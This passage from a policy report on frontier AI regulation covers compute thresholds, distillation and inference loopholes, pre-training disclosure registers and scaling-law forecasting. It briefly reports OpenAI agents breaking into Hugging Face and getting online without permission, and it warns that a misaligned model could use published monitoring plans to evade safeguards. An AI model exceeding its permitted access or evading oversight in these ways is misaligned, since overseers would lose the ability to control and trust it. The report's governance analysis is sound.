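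The other two triggers would still be useful as a backstop. Some runs grow larger than planned, and the guidelines already expect a developer whose estimate is below the threshold to keep monitoring the total and notify the Commission if it will exceed the threshold after all. A later reinforcement learning run large enough to add much to the model's abilities should require its own notice.

### What a count of training computation misses

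Hooker (2024) objected early on that many techniques greatly improve a model but are "completely ignored by compute thresholds since they don't contribute to training FLOP". In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate how much computation several of these techniques save. They warn that their figures come from experiments not designed to measure such savings.

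The clearest evidence that she was right came on 4 December 2026. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some with much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These models included some that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress and expected AI systems to speed up the search for more. He also said the Hugging Face incident had fallen outside regulation because the rules relied on the 10^26 threshold.

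*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. A reply to the post points out that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models to exceed 10^26. The statement makes Anthropic's engineers look good, but it also supports regulating Anthropic more heavily. McCandlish said that a lower threshold would probably affect his company more than most of its competitors, and Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

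A compute threshold can't do much about better algorithms, because developers find many of them in small experiments. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, or about 10^21 FLOP in total, which is a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. Scher adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a company still needs a lot of computing power to find out which ones to use.

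Distillation is a more direct way to stay under the threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher", which passes on much of the teacher's ability. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this kind of reuse can reduce the computation needed by a factor of up to about ten, and they recommend that regulators adjust for it when they count a model's training computation. With that adjustment, a student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might be treated like a model trained from scratch with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which the EU would presume to carry systemic risk.

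Reinforcement learning has weakened the link between pre-training and ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, write that when lawmakers first adopted thresholds, pre-training was thought to take about 99% of the computation. By mid-2025, industry observers put the share of post-training at 10 to 20%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which probably took well under 10^26 FLOP to train, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. Post-training still counts toward a threshold if the law includes it, as the EU's does, but a FLOP used for reinforcement learning may produce more dangerous abilities than one used for pre-training.

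The hardest case is inference, the computation a model does when it is used. A model usually answers better when it does more computation before answering. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of inference compute can make up for about 100 times less training compute. Within limits, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with 10^26, though each answer would cost far more. That cost is some protection against petty criminals, but much less against a government or the developer's own internal use. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that none of them attaches any duty to inference.

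Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to include inference compute in the count. This is difficult before training, since nobody has used the model yet and its owner can increase the amount of inference at any time. A developer could at least state how much inference it expects to use in its own research.

### Disputes over which computation counts

Even the computation that goes into training is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions a law would have to settle. Does training computation include the computation used to generate artificial training data? If a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, does the lost part count? What if a model keeps learning after release, or if a large model discovers the design that makes a small one powerful? They worry that different US states would give different answers, and that companies would arrange their training to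 stay just below the threshold.

The European Commission published its guidelines eleven days later, with answers to some of these questions. The general rule is to count everything that contributes to the model's abilities:

| Counts towards the EU threshold | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and later training that adjusts the weights | Safety tests and other purely diagnostic work |
| Generating private artificial data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating artificial data that is publicly accessible |
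| Training any existing weights that the developer merges into the model | Training the teacher model in distillation |
| | Research that helps only through what people learn from it |

Most of these choices are sensible. If safety tests counted, a developer near the threshold would have a reason to run fewer of them. Excluding the compute used to train the teacher is harder to defend. Suppose a student with 20 billion weights trains on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a private teacher with 500 billion weights generated one trillion of those tokens, which took another 10^24 FLOP. The student's official total is 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold, even if training the teacher took 10^26. The usual defence is that the teacher is itself a covered model. That holds when the same company owns both models and the teacher is subject to the law, but not when the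 teacher is foreign or is never released outside the laboratory.

The guidelines do not mention restarts, and the 30% margin of error means a developer could in good faith report slightly less than 10^25 for a run that will use almost 1.3 × 10^25. It should correct this once it sees the total rising. An error of that size hardly matters for a duty to send a notice, but it would matter a great deal if the same number decided who needed a licence.

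### Where to draw the line

A fixed compute threshold also becomes too broad over time, covering more and more models that are far behind the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computation behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, a rate that means tenfold growth in about 20 months. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens more would probably cross that threshold within months.

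Experts and EU governments asked the Commission to update the figure, which it can do without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the priorities for the year, but by April the Commission had not committed to a change.

In the United States, there is pressure to lower the threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has attacked a draft federal bill by Anthropic that would set it at 10^25 FLOPs. He wrote in October that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported. In late November he added that the costs would fall on smaller developers and help their richer rivals. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026),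 he said leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

McCandlish's disclosure four days later undermines the comparison, since some leading models evidently use less than a tenth of that. But Sacks is right that a start-up could afford a run of 10^25. On chips like those in the earlier example, it would take about seven million chip-hours. At a rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, that is about 14 million dollars, compared with 140 million for 10^26.

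A low threshold suits notification, but more expensive duties need a higher threshold or a second criterion. A company that spends $14 million on one training run can afford paperwork on the scale of the Commerce Department's proposed quarterly reports, but it might not be able to afford outside auditors and military-grade security.

Researchers have not agreed on a training compute threshold either. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), summarising Heim and Koessler, places a threshold of 10^26 operations above the frontier, 10^25 at the frontier and 10^24 below it. It describes the lowest as the most cautious choice, but one that could impose needless burdens. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only four name a figure above which training would be banned, and those figures range from 10^24 to 10^27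 operations.

### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball, who joined the White House science office soon afterwards, and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the company than the model. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They say that five to ten American companies build frontier systems.

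Covering companies based on their spending has advantages before a model is developed. Companies change more slowly than training methods, so lawmakers would not have to revise the trigger as often. Spending also includes the experiments that produce better algorithms, which the EU count leaves out. A company-wide rule can also cover dangers that are not tied to any one model, such as the theft of a valuable training method or sabotage by an employee.

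Regulating companies rather than individual models also avoids some of the arguments about timing. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could report at regular intervals, and also whenever it makes a major decision likely to produce a large gain in ability. A new pre-training run or a big reinforcement learning run on an old model would both qualify, so nobody would have to decide whether the result was a "new" model. Regular reports alone would leave the same gap as the Commerce Department's quarterly schedule.

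A company might try to escape coverage by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few developers at the frontier, the trick would be obvious. Their reply is convincing for the well-known laboratories. Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, built by companies that spend far less, and they admit they have no very good answer for those developers.

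Revenue, which California uses alongside computation, is a poor guide to who is about to train a dangerous model. A new laboratory can raise billions from investors before it sells anything, and a developer that gives its weights away may earn little from a very capable model. A spending threshold would cover the new laboratory, and it would cover the open-weight developer if that developer spends enough.

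### Thresholds on expected ability

A law could define the models it covers by their ability, since ability is what worries people. A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 did this. Pistillo and Villalobos quote its definition, which included any model trained with enough computation that it "could reasonably be expected" to match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The definition would have adjusted automatically for better algorithms, since reaching that performance would have taken less computation each year. The legislature replaced it with fixed figures before passing the bill.

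Formally, the EU also judges a model by its capabilities, specifically whether they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer can contest the 10^25 presumption with forecasts of the model's benchmark scores, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. But the notification duty that applies before training still depends on the 10^25 threshold, because nobody has yet measured the planned model's capabilities.

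The main weakness of using a model's abilities to decide which projects a law covers is that they are hard to forecast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that a standard measure of how well a model predicts text can forecast its strength after pre-training, but does not account for the reinforcement learning that follows. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. Ability is therefore a bad sole trigger, though it could still be a good ground for extending a law to a developer that would otherwise fall below its threshold.

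### Combining the tests

| Trigger | Who it would catch | Who it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planned run above 10^26 FLOP | Anyone planning a very large run, including a new firm's first | Efficient frontier models, among them most of Anthropic's 2026 releases; distilled models |
| Planned run above 10^25 FLOP | Most frontier developers, and many start-ups and open-weight developers | Distilled models; models that rely on heavy inference |
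| Revenue above 500 million dollars | Established sellers | New firms; developers that give their models away |
| Spending above 1 billion dollars a year, past or planned | The large laboratories, however they train; rich newcomers | Cheaper followers, including smaller open-weight developers |
| Expected ability | In principle, any dangerous model | Developers that forecast badly or avoid forecasting |

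Whether a law requires a developer to meet both of two tests or just one greatly affects which developers it covers. California's SB 53 requires both, which spares small companies but also exempts any developer that fails either test. The new bill SB 27 also requires both, but with different thresholds. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), its strictest rules would apply to a developer that has spent more than 1 billion dollars on frontier research in the past twelve months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Because the second test counts only models already trained, a newcomer with several billion dollars could complete its first frontier run before those rules applied to it.

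For a simple notice, requiring developers to meet either test is better than requiring both. A developer would report if it planned a training run above 10^25 FLOP or planned to spend more than $1 billion in the year. The compute test would cover new firms and open-weight developers, and the spending test would cover rich laboratories that train efficiently. More demanding duties could then apply only to developers that met both tests, counting past as well as planned runs and spending. A regulator could also have the power to add other developers whose models turned out to be unusually capable.

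Even this would not apply to someone who downloads published weights and trains them a little further. SB 1047 would have treated the result as a new covered model only if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than 10 million dollars, and few people who modify a model need nearly that much. A pre-training rule can realistically apply only to the original developer, so for open-weight models the notice has to come from a company that will not control what happens to the model later.

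## What should developers disclose before training, and to whom?

A law that requires notice before training must also specify what the notice contains. In the EU, a developer only has to send enough information to show that its model will cross the compute threshold. The Commission then knows that a large run is coming, but not whether the developer has prepared for it. A government would learn much more from the eight items on Belfield's list, and the company could provide them with little effort because it already has all of the information.

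### Belfield's eight items

At Seoul the companies promised to be open with the public, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to its benefit. They also promised to share more sensitive details with "trusted actors", such as their home governments. Belfield applies this test to each item, but in most cases he says only that someone must weigh the drawbacks against the benefits. The last column of the table goes further than he does by giving an answer for each item.

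| Information | What a government can do with it | Why a company might resist | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Reserve evaluators; help protect the run from spies and saboteurs | Competitors could guess the release date and try to beat it | Regulator; the public after release |
| Planned computation in FLOP | See whether the run crosses a legal threshold; estimate the model's ability | Reveals costs and likely performance | Regulator; a rough range for the public |
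| Datasets | Spot material that could teach dangerous skills, such as biological sequences; check defences against poisoning (harmful examples that an attacker plants in the data) | Good data is a competitive asset, and details could help copyright plaintiffs | Regulator; broad types of data for the public |
| Expected ability and risk level | Prepare for new risks; question an implausible forecast | Reveals the product's likely performance | Regulator; the expected risk level for the public |
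| Monitoring during training | Judge whether the company would notice a surprise and stop | Details could expose weaknesses | Regulator; a short summary for the public |
| Clusters: location, owner, energy source and capacity | Know where large runs take place and who is responsible; estimate emissions | Reveals costs and may attract attacks | Regulator |
| Physical, staff and computer security | Find weak points and offer help | A description could guide attackers | Regulator; for the public, only whether the company meets its own standard |
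| Evaluators, their resources and their time | Check later whether the tests took place as planned | Little reason, since companies usually publish this after training | The public |

The dates of a training run are much more useful to government evaluators than to the public. Evaluators have limited staff, and if they can plan for the end of training, they may even shorten the wait before release. Belfield sees some value in publishing the dates, because schools, universities and job centres could prepare for the new model. This seems optimistic, since a head teacher who learns that a run ends in June still doesn't know what the model will be able to do or whether it will be released.

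The public can make the best use of information about evaluators. If a developer announces before training that an outside team will have six weeks with the model, anyone can compare that promise with the release report. A developer that gave the team only two weeks would have to explain why.

It is harder to settle how much detail developers should disclose about their training data. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose in *AI Model Registries* that developers report how much data they used and tick its types on a list that includes genetic data and data on chemical toxicity. They leave out sources and copyright status because they expect companies to fight so hard over these that the scheme might stall. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers give the government a list of all the biology-related data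 used in training. The two proposals work well together, since a safety regulator needs details of hazardous material but not a list of scraped novels, which a copyright law could deal with separately.

McKernon and colleagues also advise against collecting the locations of computing clusters, since a leak could help saboteurs. Belfield replies that the largest clusters are increasingly hard to hide, and that satellite images often show their gas turbines or their connection to a power plant. He is probably right about the buildings, but a satellite image doesn't show which building hosts a particular training run or how well the company guards it. A regulator that may want to inspect the site needs the address, and should keep it confidential.

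There is another reason to keep monitoring plans secret. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that a misaligned model could use details of a company's safeguards to evade them. Models learn from text on the internet, so a plan that a company publishes could end up in its next model's training data.

Belfield's list should also cover reinforcement learning and the use of existing models to build new ones, which is increasingly common. He mentions pre-training data but not the tasks and software environments that developers use for reinforcement learning, where the trouble at OpenAI began. Kolt and colleagues do ask about training objectives, including the reward functions that determine what a model gets credit for. On the use of models to build models, Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose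 how many of the changes to their training systems a human expert reviews. They rank this among their four highest priorities.

### How the items check one another

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10^26 FLOP and reserves the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At the same 40% of its peak, the cluster could carry out roughly 3.1 × 10^26 operations in that time. The declared run would use about a third of that, so a regulator could ask what the rest is for.

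The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as the developer leaving time for failed runs, small experiments and safety tests, or planning to serve customers from the same chips. The developer could say that it expects to reach only 13% of the chips' peak, which would explain the whole gap but would be a remarkably poor result. It could also say that it will use the spare time to generate artificial training data. Under the EU guidelines, compute used to generate such data counts towards the total if the data is kept private, so this answer would mean that the declared figure was too low. Or the developer may be planning a second run that it hasn't declared. An inspector can't tell from the arithmetic which explanation is true, but could later check the developer's answer against the cluster's records.

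Officials can also check the declared computation against the size of the model and its dataset. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight used for each token, so a model that uses 200 billion weights per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer has declared 10^26 FLOP, about three quarters of the computation is unaccounted for. The developer may intend to go through the same data several times or use the rest for reinforcement learning, and an official can ask it to explain the difference.

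Some disagreement between the figures is normal. McKernon and colleagues would accept an error of 10% in a model's size and computation and 5% in its amount of data. A developer that stayed within these margins could still report figures that disagree by up to about 28%. The margins are for finished models, and figures given before training are forecasts, so an official should probably ignore a gap of a third but ask about a factor of two.

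Comparing computation with expected ability is harder. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's performance and the amount of computation and data used to train it. Belfield relies on these laws when he expects the declared figures to be in proportion. But McKernon and colleagues note that developers balance these quantities in different ways, and that researchers have found inconsistencies in one of the most influential scaling laws. If a company plans to use ten times as much computation as it did for its last model and expects no change in risk, that is a good reason to question the forecast, but it doesn't show that the company is lying.

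A dishonest developer could invent figures that fit together, and a regulator would need outside evidence, such as an audit or a cloud provider's records, to expose them. But keeping a false account consistent across eight items is harder than leaving something out, and every invented figure is another false statement for which a court could punish the company.

### What a register adds to a notice

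A notice describes one training run as its developer saw it at the time. After a few years, a regulator might have many notices and no easy way to tell which run produced which model. McKernon and colleagues propose that each country instead keep a register of frontier models, as many do for medical devices, chemicals and pesticides.

One advantage of a register is that it identifies who is responsible. When a company registers as a business, it names someone who can accept legal papers on its behalf, so anyone suing it knows whom to serve. An AI register would similarly record the developer's legal name, address and emergency contacts, and give each model a unique identifier.

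Developers would also keep the register current by confirming or correcting their entries twice a year. They would have to submit a full new entry if a new version exceeded the most capable existing one in the same family by some margin, such as 20%, in size, computation or data. For smaller changes, they would only have to report the new version's name.

The regulator could also link entries to later incidents. If the prototype had had an entry when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an official could have looked up what it was training on, who was monitoring it and whom to call. Without an entry, the official would have had to start with whatever the company chose to publish.

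McKernon and colleagues rely mainly on customers for enforcement. Businesses would have to check that any frontier model they use is registered, so a developer that failed to register would lose sales. Fines based on a percentage of annual turnover would be the secondary penalty. Before training, however, a model has no customers. The nearest equivalent at that stage would be to require cloud companies to ask for a registration number before renting out enough chips for a covered run. A laboratory that owns its data centres would avoid this check, so the law would have to rely on fines for the largest developers.

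McKernon and colleagues want registration before public release rather than before training, because developers can't report test results or the final amount of computation so early, and never release many of the models they train. Yet McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm during development, and that governments should eventually be able to see what happens at that stage. Drug companies already have to register a new drug before clinical trials, and nuclear regulators review plants from the design phase. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues for registering frontier systems whether or not their developers will deploy them. The Hugging Face incident strongly supports this view, because a register of released models would not have included OpenAI's prototype. Developers can deal with unreliable early information simply by opening an entry with forecasts and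 replacing them with measurements later.

New York will soon have a basic register of large frontier AI developers. The final version of the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, creates a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). From January 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner.

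The section makes filing a condition of developing a model but gives the office no ground for refusing a statement. Filing doesn't reveal what a company is about to train, but it lets the office know who is responsible for a model and how to reach them, and the office could later ask for more on the same form. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company covered.

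### A minimum entry and its updates

An entry for a planned run could combine Belfield's items with the identifying details that McKernon and colleagues propose:

| Field | What the developer enters before training | What requires an update |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, main owners, responsible executive, emergency contact | Change of owner, executive or contact |
| Run | Identifier, planned dates, type of training, any earlier model it builds on | Start, end or cancellation; a delay of more than two weeks |
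| Computation | Planned FLOP and how the developer estimated it | Forecast rises by more than 20% |
| Cluster | Location, operator, capacity, number of chips and dates reserved | Move to another cluster; more chips or a longer reservation |
| Data and tasks | Number of tokens, hazardous types of data, reinforcement learning environments | A new hazardous type of data; new access to the internet |
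| Expected ability | Forecast, and the risk level in the developer's own safety framework | A test during training shows a higher level than forecast |
| Safeguards | Monitoring, security level, who can stop the run | Any reduction; a break-in or escape |
| Evaluators | Names, access, number of weeks | Less time or access than planned |
| Outcome | Blank | Model enters internal use, goes on sale or is abandoned; a serious incident |

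The entry does not include the weights, code or a detailed design. McKernon and colleagues suggest describing the architecture in enough detail for an expert to tell the model apart from similar ones, but not enough to copy it. A regulator could add this description once the design is final.

Updates every six months would be too infrequent for training, since a run on the example cluster could begin and end between two of them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report on the models they use internally whenever there is a significant change, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. The same rule would suit training. Developers would report mainly when one of the events in the table occurs, and would send a confirmation if 90 days pass without one.

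Companies may object that there are too many events to report. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns that overly broad mandatory triggers may discourage companies from voluntarily sharing early warnings. The Forum would leave near misses and minor anomalies to voluntary channels. Its concern is a good reason to use numbers such as 20% and two weeks instead of a vague duty to report anything "relevant". But voluntary channels work only if someone recognises the warning, and in early July 2026 the staff who handled OpenAI's security alert did not. A firm rule that companies must report any agent that gets online without permission would have spared them from judging how serious the event was.

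### Disclosing abilities still in development

Most of the fields above describe what goes into a model. Soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who disagreed about the bill proposed that laboratories tell the public when they first observe that a model has reached a major new capability, as defined in their own safety plans. Under the proposal, published in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), a laboratory would not have to explain how it achieved the capability. It could remain anonymous by disclosing through the federal AI Safety Institute, which has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

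The two worried that a few companies, and perhaps some senior officials, might know about a world-changing system while everyone else argued about AI policy without that knowledge. Maheshwari and colleagues describe how Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for weeks, which shows on a smaller scale how this can happen. Under the proposal, the public would have learned about the model's hacking abilities when Anthropic first noticed them, if the company's safety plan counted such abilities as major.

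That proviso matters because each company writes its own plan. Companies also word their existing promises to inform governments very cautiously. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's framework as saying that if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk, "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". The paper scores this commitment at 50%, largely because words like "aim to" and "may" commit the company to little.

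Anonymity might not last long either. Kolt and colleagues point out that readers may work out a developer's identity from the tests it ran, and there are only a few laboratories to choose from. Competitors can also benefit from learning that something is possible, since they will then look for a way to do it. So a company would give away more than the proposal suggests, even if it kept its methods secret.

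However, the leading companies have already agreed to tell one another about some of these abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others have signed an agreement covering security flaws, threats and "capabilities of concern", though it is unclear how they use it. A company willing to tell its rivals about a dangerous ability can hardly refuse to tell a regulator for fear that rivals will find out.

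The proposal applies only once a model has begun to show what it can do, so it would complement a filing made before training. The filing would contain a forecast, and the later disclosure would show whether it was right. The two writers also want companies to publish the goals they train their models to follow, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do, and to publish their safety cases with sensitive parts removed. Outside scientists could then criticise the safety cases, though no regulator would have to approve them. Finally, the writers want legal protection for employees who report violations, some of whom would be the first to know that a filing was false.

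### Secrets, spies, competitors and paperwork

To protect trade secrets, Kolt and colleagues propose giving different recipients different information. Only governments would see the details of current and upcoming training runs. Other developers would receive reports on risks and safeguards, but only if they contributed reports of their own.

This protects companies from one another but makes the government's copy a tempting target. McKernon and colleagues note that in 2015 hackers, reportedly from China, stole 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office. Kolt and colleagues say a suitable agency must be able to keep secrets, understand what it reads, act on it and remain independent, and they acknowledge that governments will need time to develop such an agency. They also suggest sending cybersecurity details to a cyber agency and biological details to a biosecurity agency,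 which would limit the damage from any one leak. The official who checks the figures against one another still needs to see several of them at once, but dates, FLOP and token counts would be much less useful to a thief than a description of the company's defences.

The best reason to keep some of the filing secret, even when it contains nothing dangerous, is that competitors may react to it. Charnock and colleagues note that details of how a company divides its computing power could reveal a new pre-training run long before release, and that rivals who learned of a large shift towards internal research might speed up their own. A law meant to make development safer would then intensify the race. The obvious remedy is for companies to give the regulator exact figures at once, with publication delayed until after release. Belfield adds that this approach should not cause antitrust problems,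 which are more likely when competitors exchange such information privately.

The paperwork is a minor issue for companies of this size. The Commerce Department estimated that its quarterly reports would take each company about 330 hours a year. Even at 300 dollars an hour, that is roughly 100,000 dollars, less than a thousandth of the cost of renting chips for one run of 10^26 FLOP. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting on internal models to come from setting up procedures at the start. A fixed form might also reduce the work later. Mätzler found that the EU AI Office's first questionnaire, titled "Simple request for information" and issued in August 2026, was less simple than the title suggested.

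A more serious problem is that a disclosure duty may discourage developers from looking for what they would have to report. Kolt and colleagues warn that requiring developers to disclose test results could deter some from testing rigorously, and they suggest protecting companies from legal liability for what they report. Before training, a company might similarly avoid making an honest forecast. The law could reduce this risk by requiring a forecast and punishing only deliberate or careless falsehoods, so that companies need not fear punishment for honest mistakes.

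Opponents of licensing may also suspect that a register is the first step towards licensing. McKernon and colleagues deny that their register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they also list licences among the things it could make possible. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield describes notification as a first phase that could lead to compulsory risk assessments and, in time, to prior approval. So the suspicion is reasonable. But without a register's records, both sides can only guess whether licences are needed, and those records could also show that companies prepare well for their training runs and that a licence would add little.

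### What "transparent" can mean

If most of a filing is confidential, the public needs some other way to judge whether the disclosure system works. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a similar problem for reviews by outside evaluators who work inside a company. It lists four options: publishing nothing, publishing only the fact that a review took place, publishing a summary, and publishing a detailed report. The same options exist for filings before training.

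New York's list of developers that have filed a statement shows only that they have filed. The EU's list of models with systemic risk is similar. Article 52, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, requires the Commission to keep that list up to date while protecting trade secrets. McKernon and colleagues would let anyone search their register to see whether a model is in it, but would keep everything else confidential at first. Customers could then avoid unregistered models, but they couldn't use the register to find out whether a registered model is safe.

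A summary would be more useful, and it need not reveal much to competitors. For each planned run, it could give the developer's name, a range for the computation, the expected risk level, and who will evaluate the model and for how long. The developer could disclose exact figures after release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* would let a company remove information from a published review for reasons such as security or commercial secrecy, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar limits. The regulator would see the full text of a filing made before training and could reject deletions that only spared the company embarrassment.

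The regulator should also have to publish information about its own work, such as how many runs companies declared each year, how many filings led to further questions, how often companies corrected their figures and how many companies it fined. With so few developers, readers might guess which company some of the numbers refer to, but knowing whether anyone reads the filings is worth that risk.

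## Can a model's dangers be predicted before it is trained?

A developer filling in a form before training can look up the dates, chips and dataset, but must forecast what the model will be able to do. A regulator deciding whether to approve the run would rely on that forecast. Developers can predict one property of a planned model quite precisely, but not the one regulators most need to know.

### Scaling laws

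That property is loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability of coming next. The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability, does the same for every token in a test text, and averages the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

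In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula, a scaling law, to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because many different words could follow "I really like". A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too little text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly those two terms shrink. Researchers find all five constants by fitting the formula to small models. Hoffmann and colleagues got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

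For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times as many weights and tokens, which takes a hundred times as much computation, it gives 1.81. Developers pay for such small improvements because these have often come with large gains in ability.

The constants hold only for a particular dataset and way of training, and they are easy to get wrong. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to DeepMind's results and got different constants. With these, the same hundredfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.09 instead of 0.12. They also calculated that error margins as narrow as DeepMind's would have required over 600,000 experiments, while DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. A regulator should therefore ask how a developer calculated the range around a forecast.

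OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration of such a forecast in 2023, with GPT-4. It trained small models by the same methods, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitted a curve to their losses. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on a body of the company's own code, and the prediction was very close. It also predicted fairly well how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But OpenAI reported that GPT-4 reversed the trend on a test called hindsight neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on the test than smaller ones, but GPT-4 got almost everything right.

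### Forecasting particular abilities

Since then, researchers have tried to forecast scores on individual tests. A common method predicts the loss from the size of the model and its dataset, then converts the loss into a share of correct answers. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI did this with small models that took 1% of the computation of their two target models. Their forecasts were within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests and off by an average of 6.9 points on four others. The larger target model took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, far less than a frontier model.

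Published successes may also make performance seem more predictable than it is. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues at New York University reanalysed existing data in 2025 and found that scores rose predictably with scale in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the pattern.

Agents' performance is harder to forecast than multiple-choice scores. Also in 2025, Govind Pimpale and colleagues used release dates to predict models' general ratings, and used those ratings to predict how well agents would do. They expected the best agents to complete 87% of the software repairs in the SWE-bench Verified test by the start of 2026. The best published score by then was about 81%, so the forecast was good. But they were forecasting what the whole industry would achieve by a certain date, and a regulator needs to know about a single planned model.

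Industry trends can also break. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview jumped above the trend again. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. A regulator relying on the trend would have badly underestimated Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities alarmed the White House.

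### Why a low loss does not settle whether a model is dangerous

Loss is an average over a test text, and dangerous knowledge makes up very little of it. Suppose one token in a million concerns how to grow a pathogen, and a new model gives the correct token a probability of 54% in those cases, up from its predecessor's 20%. This big improvement lowers the overall loss by only about 0.000001, which is too small to detect with any scaling law.

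Producing the right words is also different from helping someone build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum describes a more direct test, in which some novices simulate a core sequence of steps in a biological attack with the model and others do so without it, and testers compare their success rates. The result depends on how well the model explains, whether it refuses, and what people do with its answers. Nobody can run this test on a model before it is trained, and results from an earlier model are only a rough guide to the new one.

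Pre-training loss is even less useful for predicting whether a model will follow instructions. A model that predicts text well can continue a story about an obedient assistant or a treacherous one, and later training largely determines which one it behaves like. Its behaviour also depends heavily on the instructions it is given and the surrounding software, as OpenAI found when it repeated the Hugging Face test, and neither affects pre-training loss.

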